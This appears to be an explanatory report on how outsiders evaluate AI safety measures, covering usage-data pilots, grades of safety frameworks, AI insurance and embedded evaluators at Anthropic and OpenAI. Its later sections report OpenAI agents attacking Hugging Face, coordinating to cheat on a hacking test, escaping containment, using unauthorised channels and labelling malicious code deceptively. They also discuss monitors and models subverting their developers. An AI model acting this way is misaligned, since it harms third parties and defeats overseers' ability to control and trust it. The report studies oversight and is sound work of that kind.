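Researchers also can't learn how a safeguard affects ordinary users by attacking it, because only the company has those users' conversations. In spring 2026, Anthropic let the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR study some of this data. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), published that August, describes the pilot as probably the first time outsiders had run public, independent studies on an AI company's usage data.

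Nobody outside Anthropic read any conversations. Each group wrote questions, such as what kind of guidance a user wanted, and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations. Software then sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers saw only each category's description and size. The data came from personal accounts, so the pilot couldn't cover business customers or developers who build products on Claude.

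Anthropic could review the work only to check its accuracy and to protect users' privacy, the company's confidential information and information that might help people break its rules. The researchers could otherwise publish whatever they found, including results that embarrassed Anthropic. They had about 60 days to analyse the data and send Anthropic a first write-up.

"Accuracy" is the loosest of these grounds, since a company could use it to dispute a conclusion it disliked. Anthropic says it asked only for corrections to how the write-ups described its method. It also released the same data the researchers received, so others can check their conclusions. But Anthropic paid for the analysis and chose groups it already knew and trusted.

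Anthropic withheld or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the categories for each group, and told the researchers why. It shared most categories that described misuse, but held back those that described how users got around its safeguards. The precaution is reasonable because an attacker could copy the methods, but those are the categories that someone judging the safeguards would most want to see.

None of the three groups set out to test a safety measure. The Stanford researchers, for example, found that people gave Claude consequential work in over half of the conversations. The data would also be poorly suited to estimating how much misuse a safeguard prevents. Anthropic warns that Claude's descriptions tend to assume the worst and advises against using the categories to measure how common a harm is.

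METR's part of the pilot suggests how a test might work. Anthropic chose conversations from before and after the release of a new Claude model, so that METR could compare how much time each version saved programmers. Researchers could similarly count how many harmless requests Claude refused before and after a new filter was introduced. They would need a classifier whose accuracy someone had checked, and Anthropic would have to avoid changing the model in the same week.

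### Grading the rulebooks

Policy researchers can work with even less access, because many study documents that companies have published. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025, revised 2026), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the safety frameworks of 12 companies. These documents set out how a company will identify serious risks, what protections it will add and who will make the decisions.

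The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, used 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100% and took a weighted average. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so unrealistic standards don't fully explain the low scores.

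Anyone can check the 780 grades because the researchers published their reasons for each one. This is an advantage over a confidential review, especially because SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. But the grades measure only what a company has promised.

Stelling and colleagues graded companies' frameworks on whether they described a process, not on how good the process was. A company that promised to have outsiders attack its filters every three months would get a higher grade for the promise, even if the attackers succeeded every time. A rival with excellent filters but a vague two-page policy would score badly. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say that judging the quality of a process would take internal documents and data on how well the protections perform.

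Companies also break their promises or change them. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual document for test results, although it had committed in its framework to share such results. The Anthropic policy that earned the top grade dated from May 2025, before the company dropped its pledge to pause.

The ranking depends on what the graders read. In one comparison, Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, but AI Lab Watch, a project that also considers companies' research and other publications, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. A customer can't learn from either comparison whose safeguards stop more attacks.

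Grading is more useful for finding out whether a company has promised anything an outsider could later check. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but a violation is difficult to prove if the framework is vague. Stelling and colleagues want companies to state in advance how much risk they will accept and how well their protections must work to stay within that limit. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining the acceptable risk, so a researcher who measured a filter's failure rate might find nothing in the company's framework to compare it with.

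## The case for insurers

An insurer that overrates an AI company's safety filter charges too little for coverage and pays the difference in claims. If it underrates the filter, it charges too much and may lose the customer to a rival. A researcher who grades the company's safety framework too generously loses no money when the filter fails. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that the risk of losing money gives insurers a reason to be accurate that auditors lack when the developer chooses and pays them.

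*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that firms already selling checks on AI systems risk their reputations but have no money at stake comparable to the risks they assess. By some estimates, the UK alone has more than 500 of these firms. An insurer could hire one, and would want it to find the problems before the insurer sold a policy.

### From questionnaire to claim

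Underwriting means deciding whether to insure someone, on what terms and at what price. An airline might want cover for a chatbot that answers questions about refunds, for example, because Air Canada had to honour a discount that its chatbot made up.

The underwriter first asks what the airline's chatbot can do, what safeguards it has and who is responsible for it. The answers are weak evidence on their own, because the airline knows its system far better than the insurer and wants to sound careful. The insurer can then require controls as a condition of cover, such as a filter that checks answers against the airline's published policy, staff approval for large refunds, and logs of every conversation. If the airline lets these lapse, the insurer may be able to refuse a claim.

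Trout and colleagues also want insurers to carry out or require red-teaming and performance tests, and to repeat them while the policy runs, because AI systems and attacks change within months. They cite researchers who tried to extract copyrighted texts from several companies' models. The models were similar in ability and age, but the results varied greatly, apparently because of differences in safeguards that a questionnaire could easily have missed.

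The test results help set the premium, the price of the policy. The simplest premium is the chance of a claim multiplied by its average cost, plus the insurer's expenses, profit and a margin for uncertainty. Failure rates in tests can partly replace the claims history that insurers don't yet have for AI. Trout and colleagues also want premiums to reflect how much a customer uses AI, since a busier chatbot has more chances to fail. An airline with better safeguards would pay less, which would give it a reason to install them.

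When a customer files a claim, the insurer investigates what went wrong. Over time it can compare claims from customers with and without a given control, then change its requirements. This is how cyber insurers eventually agreed on some minimum controls, including multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login.

Insurance claims come from real failures, which a red team can only imitate. But comparing claims isn't a controlled experiment. Companies that adopt a safety measure early are probably more careful in other ways, so they might have fewer claims even if the measure did nothing. Judging whether the measure works requires separating its effect from the effect of that general care, which an insurer doesn't need to do to set a good price.

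### Two readings of Underwriters Laboratories

American property insurers faced a new kind of fire risk from electrical equipment, and in 1894 they founded what became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). It wrote standards, tested products against them and certified those that passed. Insurers and shops came to rely on its mark, and building codes later required certified products.

One of UL's later standards covers devices that cut the power when they detect a dangerous electrical arc. UL investigated the technology in 1995 and published the standard in late 1996, and the US electrical code required the devices from 1999. Government engineers estimated that the devices could prevent at least half of electrical fires. Trout and colleagues report that home fires involving electrical failure fell roughly 27%, from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. Houses and appliances also changed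 in those years, so the drop doesn't show how much the devices contributed.

Weil argues that UL earned its authority while it answered to insurers, who paid for its mistakes. Manufacturers now pay for UL's tests, and people who want the state to license private verifiers, whom AI developers would hire, cite UL as proof that a tester can stay honest when the company it tests is paying. Weil thinks this arrangement works today because the people who buy a product are usually the people it might hurt, so they demand a mark they can trust. A rogue AI model, however, could attack a company that never bought it, and the developer's customers might not care enough to insist on strict testing.

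Weil's argument applies better to frontier developers than to the airline, whose chatbot mostly harms its own customers. Both sides also compare AI to products that don't change. UL can test one fuse and expect the next million to behave the same way, but a developer can change a model overnight, and attackers keep searching for requests that get past its safeguards.

### What insurers sell, and what they exclude

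The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including one of Anthropic's cofounders, Fortune (2025) reported. It sells cover of up to $50 million per customer, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Customers must first certify their AI agents against AIUC-1, a standard that AIUC writes and revises every quarter.

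Under AIUC-1, outside evaluators test the agent every quarter, and it must reach set scores. The standard also requires filters that limit made-up answers by checking whether an answer has support in a source. BSI, a British standards and certification body, audits customers' policies and processes for the same certificate. Trout and colleagues compared AIUC-1 with three other standards and found that only AIUC-1 required particular test scores. They disclose that three of them, including the lead author, work for AIUC.

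CSIS describes several other products. Armilla sells up to $25 million of cover for made-up or inaccurate answers, poor performance and breaches of regulations. Testudo covers lawsuits over generative AI. Since 2018, the reinsurer Munich Re has sold a policy that pays out when a model's accuracy falls below a level agreed in advance. A similar policy could cover a safeguard, for example by paying out when a filter misses more than an agreed share of attacks. The insurer would then have a direct financial reason to measure how often the filter fails.

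Armilla is a managing general agent, a firm that sells and often underwrites policies while other insurers carry the losses. The firm that judges a safeguard may therefore not pay when the safeguard fails, although the insurers can drop an agent that underwrites badly.

Large insurers are mostly moving away from covering AI. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurance groups have applied to exclude AI risks from standard business policies, and that state regulators have approved over 80% of these requests. W.R. Berkley's proposed exclusion applies to claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose cover over an accusation alone. AIG has asked for permission to use an exclusion but says it has no current plans to do so. TechInformed reports that Aon, a large insurance broker, found that insurers are responding mainly by changing policy wording and offering selective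 products.

CSIS reproduces a chart showing whether eight kinds of business insurance cover 14 AI risks. Cover is available in 13 of the 112 combinations, limited in nine and excluded in 90. A business can still get cover for injuries and property damage under liability policies, for privacy breaches under cyber policies, and for discrimination by hiring software under employment policies.

Many existing policies don't mention AI at all. Trout and colleagues estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in such "silent" cover, which nobody has priced. Insurers won't test AI agents they don't know they cover, and they have no financial reason to test agents they have excluded.

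Most of the new products cover businesses that use AI models, not the companies that train them. The AIUC-1 standard has no controls for model developers, so an auditor using it can test whether an airline's AI agent resists attacks but wouldn't examine OpenAI's internal monitoring or Anthropic's release rules. CSIS cites a report that OpenAI has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, far less than the claims against it. Some large technology companies are insured by their own subsidiaries, known as captives, and this adds no independent judge of their safety measures.

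It is unclear whether any insurer has published claims data showing that a control on an AI system reduced losses. CSIS calls the absence of loss data one of the largest barriers to insuring AI, so such evidence would be surprising now. Trout and colleagues estimate that incidents per unit of AI use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, because their index of incidents doubled each year while their index of use grew about 350% a year. They warn that the data is noisy and combines very different kinds of harm. The fall can't be attributed to any one control, and it could also reflect users learning where AI is reliable.

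Much of the case for insurance comes from people who would profit from it. Trout, a consultant to AIUC, wrote *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* with Dattani and Kvist, two of its founders. Dattani also sits on the board of METR, and Kvist used to work at Anthropic. CSIS received funding for its paper from Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the plan for licensed verifiers. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some industry figures consider AIUC's warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products. Trout did the research for his longer academic argument before he joined AIUC and without its money, so the argument isn't simply marketing.

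### Where the insurer's interest stops

The numbers in this example are invented. An AI company has a 2% chance each year of a failure that causes $5 billion of harm, and its insurer has agreed to pay at most $50 million. A safety measure would cut the chance to 1%. The yearly savings are:

insurer: (0.02 − 0.01) × $50 million = $0.5 million

society: (0.02 − 0.01) × $5 billion = $50 million

Suppose the company will adopt the measure only if a $2 million test shows that it works. Society would recover the cost of the test in about two weeks, but the insurer would need four years, and a rival that heard the result could offer the company a lower premium before then.

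An insurer with 100 such customers could save $50 million a year from the same test and would pay for it. But society would save $5 billion, so the insurer would still get only a hundredth of the benefit. The insured company has some reason to prevent harm above its policy limit, as long as a court could make it pay and it has the money.

The limit also affects which measures an insurer has reason to test. Suppose another measure leaves the chance of failure at 2% but reduces the harm from $5 billion to $500 million, perhaps because staff can shut down a rogue agent sooner. Society saves $90 million a year on average, but the insurer saves nothing because it pays $50 million if the failure happens, with or without the measure.

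### Too few claims, or thousands at once

Even below the limit, claims may be too rare to show whether a measure works. An insurer would need about 2,300 policy-years with the measure and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the yearly claim rate from 2% to 1%, at the usual 5% significance level. An insurer with 200 customers, half of them using the measure, would take about 23 years to collect that much data. By then the AI systems and the attacks would have changed many times.

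Trout and colleagues accept that past claims will be a poor guide, so they want insurers to rely on tests. They also point out that nuclear insurers priced their risk well with very little history. Those insurers expected a serious incident about once in 400 reactor-years, which was roughly right, while a government report of the time gave a figure of once in 20,000. But reactors change slowly, and inspectors can visit every one. A good estimate of the overall risk also doesn't show which safety measure lowered it.

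Trout (2026) argues in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that even crude pricing helps, because a company that uses more AI would pay more and so might take fewer risks. That may be true, but an insurer that sets prices only by a company's size and AI use isn't judging its safety measures.

Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. According to CSIS, the scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that insurers competed on price and breadth of coverage while their security requirements stayed shallow and unevenly enforced. CSIS answers that cyber insurers lacked good ways to inspect their customers, and Trout says that some now scan customers' systems continuously. Both replies depend on insurers having access, and an AI developer would have to let an insurer see much more than an outside scan can reveal. CSIS notes that underwriters can't properly assess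 models with restricted release, such as Anthropic's Mythos.

Failures that happen together are a separate problem. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $50 million claim. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will almost never see more than 20. If all the customers use the same model and fail together, the average yearly cost is still $500 million, but it comes as a $50 billion bill on average once in a hundred years, which the insurer might not survive.

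This worry is realistic because three companies supply the models for over 80% of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Insurers currently protect themselves by setting low coverage limits and excluding large failures at those three suppliers. The exclusions also remove insurers' reason to ask whether the suppliers' own safety measures work.

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to provide almost no cover for catastrophes above $50 billion, such as AI-enabled bioterrorism. They concede that insurers will always struggle to price or control criminal misuse. An insurer is therefore a poor judge of a biological weapons filter, because the filter might prevent a disaster without ever affecting an ordinary claim.

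### Mandates, shared data and backstops

Weil proposes making insurance compulsory for frontier developers. A developer has little reason to insure against a catastrophe that would bankrupt it, since it couldn't pay the damages anyway. The government would set a minimum amount of cover and check that insurers could pay claims, which takes no expertise in AI. Major changes, such as a new training run, would trigger a new assessment. In the example above, raising the policy limit to $500 million would increase the insurer's yearly saving to $5 million, enough to pay for the $2 million test within five months.

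Weil admits that the largest risks would still have little effect on the premium, because the insurer would go bankrupt along with the developer. He would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of extreme risks. He also argues that tighter security, stronger containment and closer monitoring reduce both ordinary losses and catastrophes. This seems right for those measures, but the argument doesn't apply to the biological weapons filter.

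Shared claims data could ease the shortage of evidence. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers and American anaesthetists pooled confidential claims and used them to recommend safer practices that every anaesthetist could use. Doctors who adopted these practices paid 15–25% less for insurance. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. The project had no comparison group, but Trout and colleagues write that it is widely regarded as a major cause of the decline.

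Insurers usually guard claims data because it helps them set better prices than their rivals. Trout and colleagues say that US competition law allows insurers to pool claims and that commercial rivalry is the main obstacle. They expect AI data to go out of date so quickly that hoarding it won't benefit insurers for long, though an insurer could equally conclude that old data isn't worth sharing. Customers also have reasons for secrecy. Trout writes that cyber insurers have sometimes supplied lawyers who stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. CSIS proposes a government database that would accept anonymous reports of routine incidents, with a legal duty to report severe ones in healthcare and critical infrastructure.

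CSIS suggests a government backstop for losses beyond private cover, with layers modeled on American nuclear insurance. Private insurers would pay about the first $500 million, a fund financed by the whole industry would pay up to the low tens of billions, and the government would pay above that. CSIS would prepare the backstop now but wait for better loss data before introducing it. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think worries about whether AI is insurable will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. If they are right, the government might never have to pay.

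Public money alone compensates victims without giving anyone a new reason to test. The industry's layer might give developers a reason, because each would have to help pay for its rivals' accidents. In the example, private cover and the industry fund would together bear the full $5 billion, so nearly all of the $50 million yearly saving would go to companies that could afford the test. Trout would go further and have the developers form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, as nuclear operators did. No single developer would control the mutual, but they would jointly own the institution that judged their safety measures.

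## What outside evaluators may see and publish

Insurers need internal access from the developer to price a safety measure sensibly, and other outside evaluators need it to judge whether the measure works. The contract that grants this access usually also limits what they can publish.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to loosen these limits. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on 12 September for the industry to slow down, and the French technology site Clubic reports that embedded evaluators were the first step of his plan. According to Reuters, he wanted them to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman announced the same day that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving evaluators more access, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't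 look independent at all* (2026) says he committed to "employee-like access". Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

Under the pledges, an embedded evaluator is supposed to see as much as an employee does and still be free to write about it. This combination is rare, because employees can publish almost none of what they see, and outside researchers, who can publish what they like, see little. The companies understandably became nervous about the details.

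Evaluators set out their own terms that month in the AI Evaluator Forum's letter on embedded evaluators. They asked for editorial control, broad access to the companies, and protection from retaliation. By October, the letter had more than 200 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI had already tried a short version of such an arrangement. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigate at its offices. The investigation was planned for two days at the end of July (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

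In their first report, the investigators raised questions about how OpenAI had put its data together. OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August to clear these up and run more experiments. In their second report, they noted that the data was still incomplete, so they returned on 15 and 16 August and received a fuller set of transcripts.

On the last visit, the investigators corrected at least one misunderstanding. The agents' messages often contained the word PHASEONE, which the investigators had taken for a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. They learned that it was an agent's name, and usually referred to one that organised much of the agents' effort to cheat on their hacking test. If OpenAI had kept the investigators to two days, the public account of who coordinated the agents might have been wrong.

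The investigators eventually had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' raw reasoning. But they couldn't question the internal model that did most of the hacking, because OpenAI had shut it down and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. So the investigators could read the agents' stated reasons for joining the attack, but couldn't change the task to see whether that model would still attack.

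They were also short of time. Each transcript was extremely long, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read them. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. One AI analyst reported that an agent had submitted malicious code with an innocent-looking label, but the analyst didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

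*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists the effectiveness of safeguards among the topics excluded by the agreement, along with the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. Nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July, although OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May and that the breach of its own systems continued after 13 July. The investigators could therefore describe in detail what the agents did after containment failed, but could not assess the containment or the repairs.

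The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that in July METR had called for deeper investigations of serious incidents, preferably by independent researchers. It wanted them to examine what drove the misbehaviour and how training and deployment had produced those motives. The six days spent with one week's records covered part of the first question and very little of the second.

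### What OpenAI cut, and what the authors softened

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact anything else that wasn't already public. The private report contained more than 100 verbatim passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. The investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI also removed part of one agent's name and some figures about the transcripts.

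According to a statement on the report's first page, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. Such a statement is useful because it lets an evaluator warn readers about a serious gap without revealing the redacted information, though readers still have to trust the evaluator's judgement about what was important.

The investigators also changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of the report after hearing from OpenAI. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues write that METR depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say both concerns affected their judgement in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but that they stand by their claims and conclusions.

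It's hard to say how much this matters. The report still included the unflattering finding that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on another company. Softer emphasis is less serious than a missing fact, but it could mislead a politician who reads only the summary. Outsiders can't compare the published version with what the authors would have written if they hadn't needed OpenAI again.

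Commenters on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, disagreed about the result of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. One thought the team was far too small and the scope far too narrow. Another argued that nobody should call the report independent, since OpenAI could edit it and refuse to cooperate next time. This commenter wanted investigators to have powers like those of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. A third pointed out that OpenAI had at least let the team return twice when its access was insufficient.

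### Trade secrets and editorial control

OpenAI set stricter terms when one researcher each from METR and Redwood reviewed its internal monitoring from 21 July to 11 August and found weaknesses. According to the Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary that the company could redact. The researchers had agreed not to disclose any redactions on their own, so readers couldn't know whether the summary was missing something important.

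The September pledges seemed to rule out such terms, but Reuters reported in October that both companies had been seeking significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies still wanted strict editorial control as of 5 October. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by 8 October.

The companies mainly feared that evaluators would carry secrets to a rival. The remedies under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. These precautions are ordinary in other industries, but in AI a trade secret can also be evidence of danger. For example, details of how a developer rewards a model during training are commercially valuable, and they may also explain why the model cheats.

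Anthropic replied that the report didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said it normally redacted confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions, though it evidently didn't follow this practice in the summer test of its monitors.

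A company with a right of approval can block a report entirely, perhaps without the public ever hearing of it, while one that can only redact has to let the conclusion through, though readers may find it unconvincing without the evidence. Reuters also saw an existing contract that lets a developer keep confidential information out of an evaluator's report by withholding consent. How much the developer can keep out under such a clause depends largely on who decides what is confidential.

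Unstated expectations may constrain evaluators more than their contracts do. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Transluce and Goodfire are research labs that study how AI models behave and work internally. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Clubic describe Anthropic's terms, and Mowshowitz quotes many of the terms that OpenAI and its assessors published.

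| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six METR employees; no end date reported | Apollo: six people for four months. Transluce: six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 |
| Subject | Risk levels, incidents and company practices | A set topic for each assessor |
| Systems | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can use | Resources chosen for each evaluation, such as source code, training data and monitoring systems |
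| Staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with a colleague | OpenAI picks the staff Apollo can speak to; Transluce can speak only to researchers OpenAI has approved |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, and model architecture unless Anthropic clears it | For Apollo, anything OpenAI withholds because of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property |
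| Publishing what staff say | No special rule reported | Apollo needs OpenAI's formal attestation, or has to establish the finding independently |
| Power to block findings | None over findings on risk, incidents and practices | Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR can object publicly without revealing the content | For Apollo, confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable; Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions |

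Anthropic lists what METR can't see, while OpenAI mostly lists what its assessors can. An evaluator who can browse may find a record they wouldn't have known to request. One who works from an agreed list depends on the company to think of everything relevant, including unfavorable results.

METR's access still has gaps. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it says it generally tries to share such details when the stakes justify it. Architecture can matter to safety because a new design might let a model do more reasoning that monitors can't read.

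Even narrow categories of redaction can remove a lot of material, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's November assessment showed. METR can now complain publicly about such cuts. That may embarrass Anthropic into making fewer of them, but it doesn't let readers check the reasoning.

The promise of no veto doesn't seem to cover everything METR does at Anthropic. Anthropic could have vetoed the review of its risk report that METR published five days after the announcement. Clubic reports that the embedded team works separately from METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects, who can't see its work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but fewer people at METR can check the team's conclusions.

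Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR is the only one in the top tier. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly dispute. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after its current review.

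Starting new partners at the lowest level makes sense if Anthropic needs to find out whether they can keep secrets and do the work. But Anthropic decides when they move up, so Amodei's phrase "without editorial control" described one evaluator's position in October rather than a general rule.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks, and admits that the comparison isn't perfect. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who points out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, with decades of experience behind the process. He argues that six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. Krell's company sells security services, so he has an interest in more testing, but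 his point seems right. Bank examiners also come from a regulator, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

### Which safety measures they will test

METR's work at Anthropic is the broadest, covering the company's practices as well as its models. METR could, for example, check whether staff follow up on alarms about misbehaving agents. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, so it is checking an argument rather than trying to break a filter. The work planned for Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, is closer to an effectiveness test because it includes red-teaming, evaluating the models' alignment and testing their safeguards.

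OpenAI's four assessments focus on models during training and internal use, not on misuse filters in public products. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each assessor will do.

Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. It will assess four claims:

- Training didn't give models an incentive to subvert their developers.
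- Demanding evaluations and red-teaming don't bring out such behaviour.
- Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

Three of these claims are about the models. Only the one about detection directly concerns a safety measure, but the others partly depend on it. Finding no attempts in OpenAI's internal records would be reassuring only if Apollo could have recognised one. Apollo plans one report on training incentives and another on the remaining claims, and both will list the questions it couldn't assess.

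METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI chose the run, but METR can set its own priorities within it and will see checkpoints (saved versions of the model from different points in training) and the monitors' records. Comparing METR's findings with those records could provide a rough test of the monitors. If METR found 20 serious incidents and the monitors had flagged 15, they would have missed a quarter of the incidents METR found, plus any that METR also missed. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but haven't settled its scope.

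Transluce will assess whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough and what they leave out, but it won't directly measure any safeguard. Its planned second visit might be more revealing, because OpenAI intends to share information about how test results affect decisions to release a model. Outsiders rarely get this information.

Goodfire will study models' internal workings during training to help OpenAI find and fix unwanted behaviour. OpenAI says the findings are mainly for its own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of them. Part of Goodfire's work, like AISI's, will therefore be helping to build what an independent judge would have to assess.

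Most results from these plans are still to come. In late November, when OpenAI's pilot was about a week old, METR's list of publications included nothing from it.

### When staff talk to evaluators

Apollo's attestation rule gives OpenAI some control over what Apollo can publish from staff interviews. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a weekend so a training run could finish on time. Apollo can publish this if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent proof, such as a gap in the logs. Without either, Apollo can't publish what the engineer said, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm it and explain how this limits its conclusions.

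Such a rule has some justification, since an engineer may misremember or know only part of the story, and a company shouldn't have to answer for every rumour in its offices. OpenAI may also have had legal risk in mind, since California sued it the week it announced the pilot, alleging a pattern of incidents in which the company lost control of its AI. But some important facts about a company are never written down. If a manager quietly told someone to ignore an alarm, Apollo would probably need OpenAI's permission to say so.

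Interviews also depend on employees being willing to speak frankly. In early October, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, the three safety researchers who then wrote to its oversight bodies. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation. He wrote that the company told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, and that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

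Korbak believes the real reason OpenAI fired him was his repeated warnings that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

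OpenAI denies this. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* quotes a statement from OpenAI's research leaders, who said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. They wrote that the "significant breach of trust" went beyond what the researchers' letter described, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They declined to give details because the company generally keeps employment matters private. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that OpenAI also said the misconduct involved more than sharing information with an outside organisation.

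Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't fairly publish, and the researchers can hardly rebut an accusation that nobody has spelled out. An OpenAI engineer who gets a question from Apollo has to guess how much they can share.

Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but METR was among the assessors OpenAI signed in November. All three researchers still criticised the new terms, arguing that they make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. Balesni recalled that shortly before he left, outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He had asked colleagues why these negotiations were happening at all when Altman had already promised employee-like access.

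### Did OpenAI keep its pledge?

Mowshowitz thinks it didn't, although he considers the four assessors good choices and is glad they will do the work. He points out that the engagements are short, that assessors can't read the company's internal chat, and that OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four will mainly check whether OpenAI follows its safety rules and commitments, which he sees as the central task of an embedded evaluator.

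Mother Jones adds that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of an assessor's team. It contrasts the pilot with METR's view in October that researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but a footnote in OpenAI's announcement supports part of the criticism by describing METR's assessment as "less expansive" than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. Nathan Calvin, a commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes, calls METR's part of the pilot extremely narrow but considers the collaborations reasonable if they are a first step.

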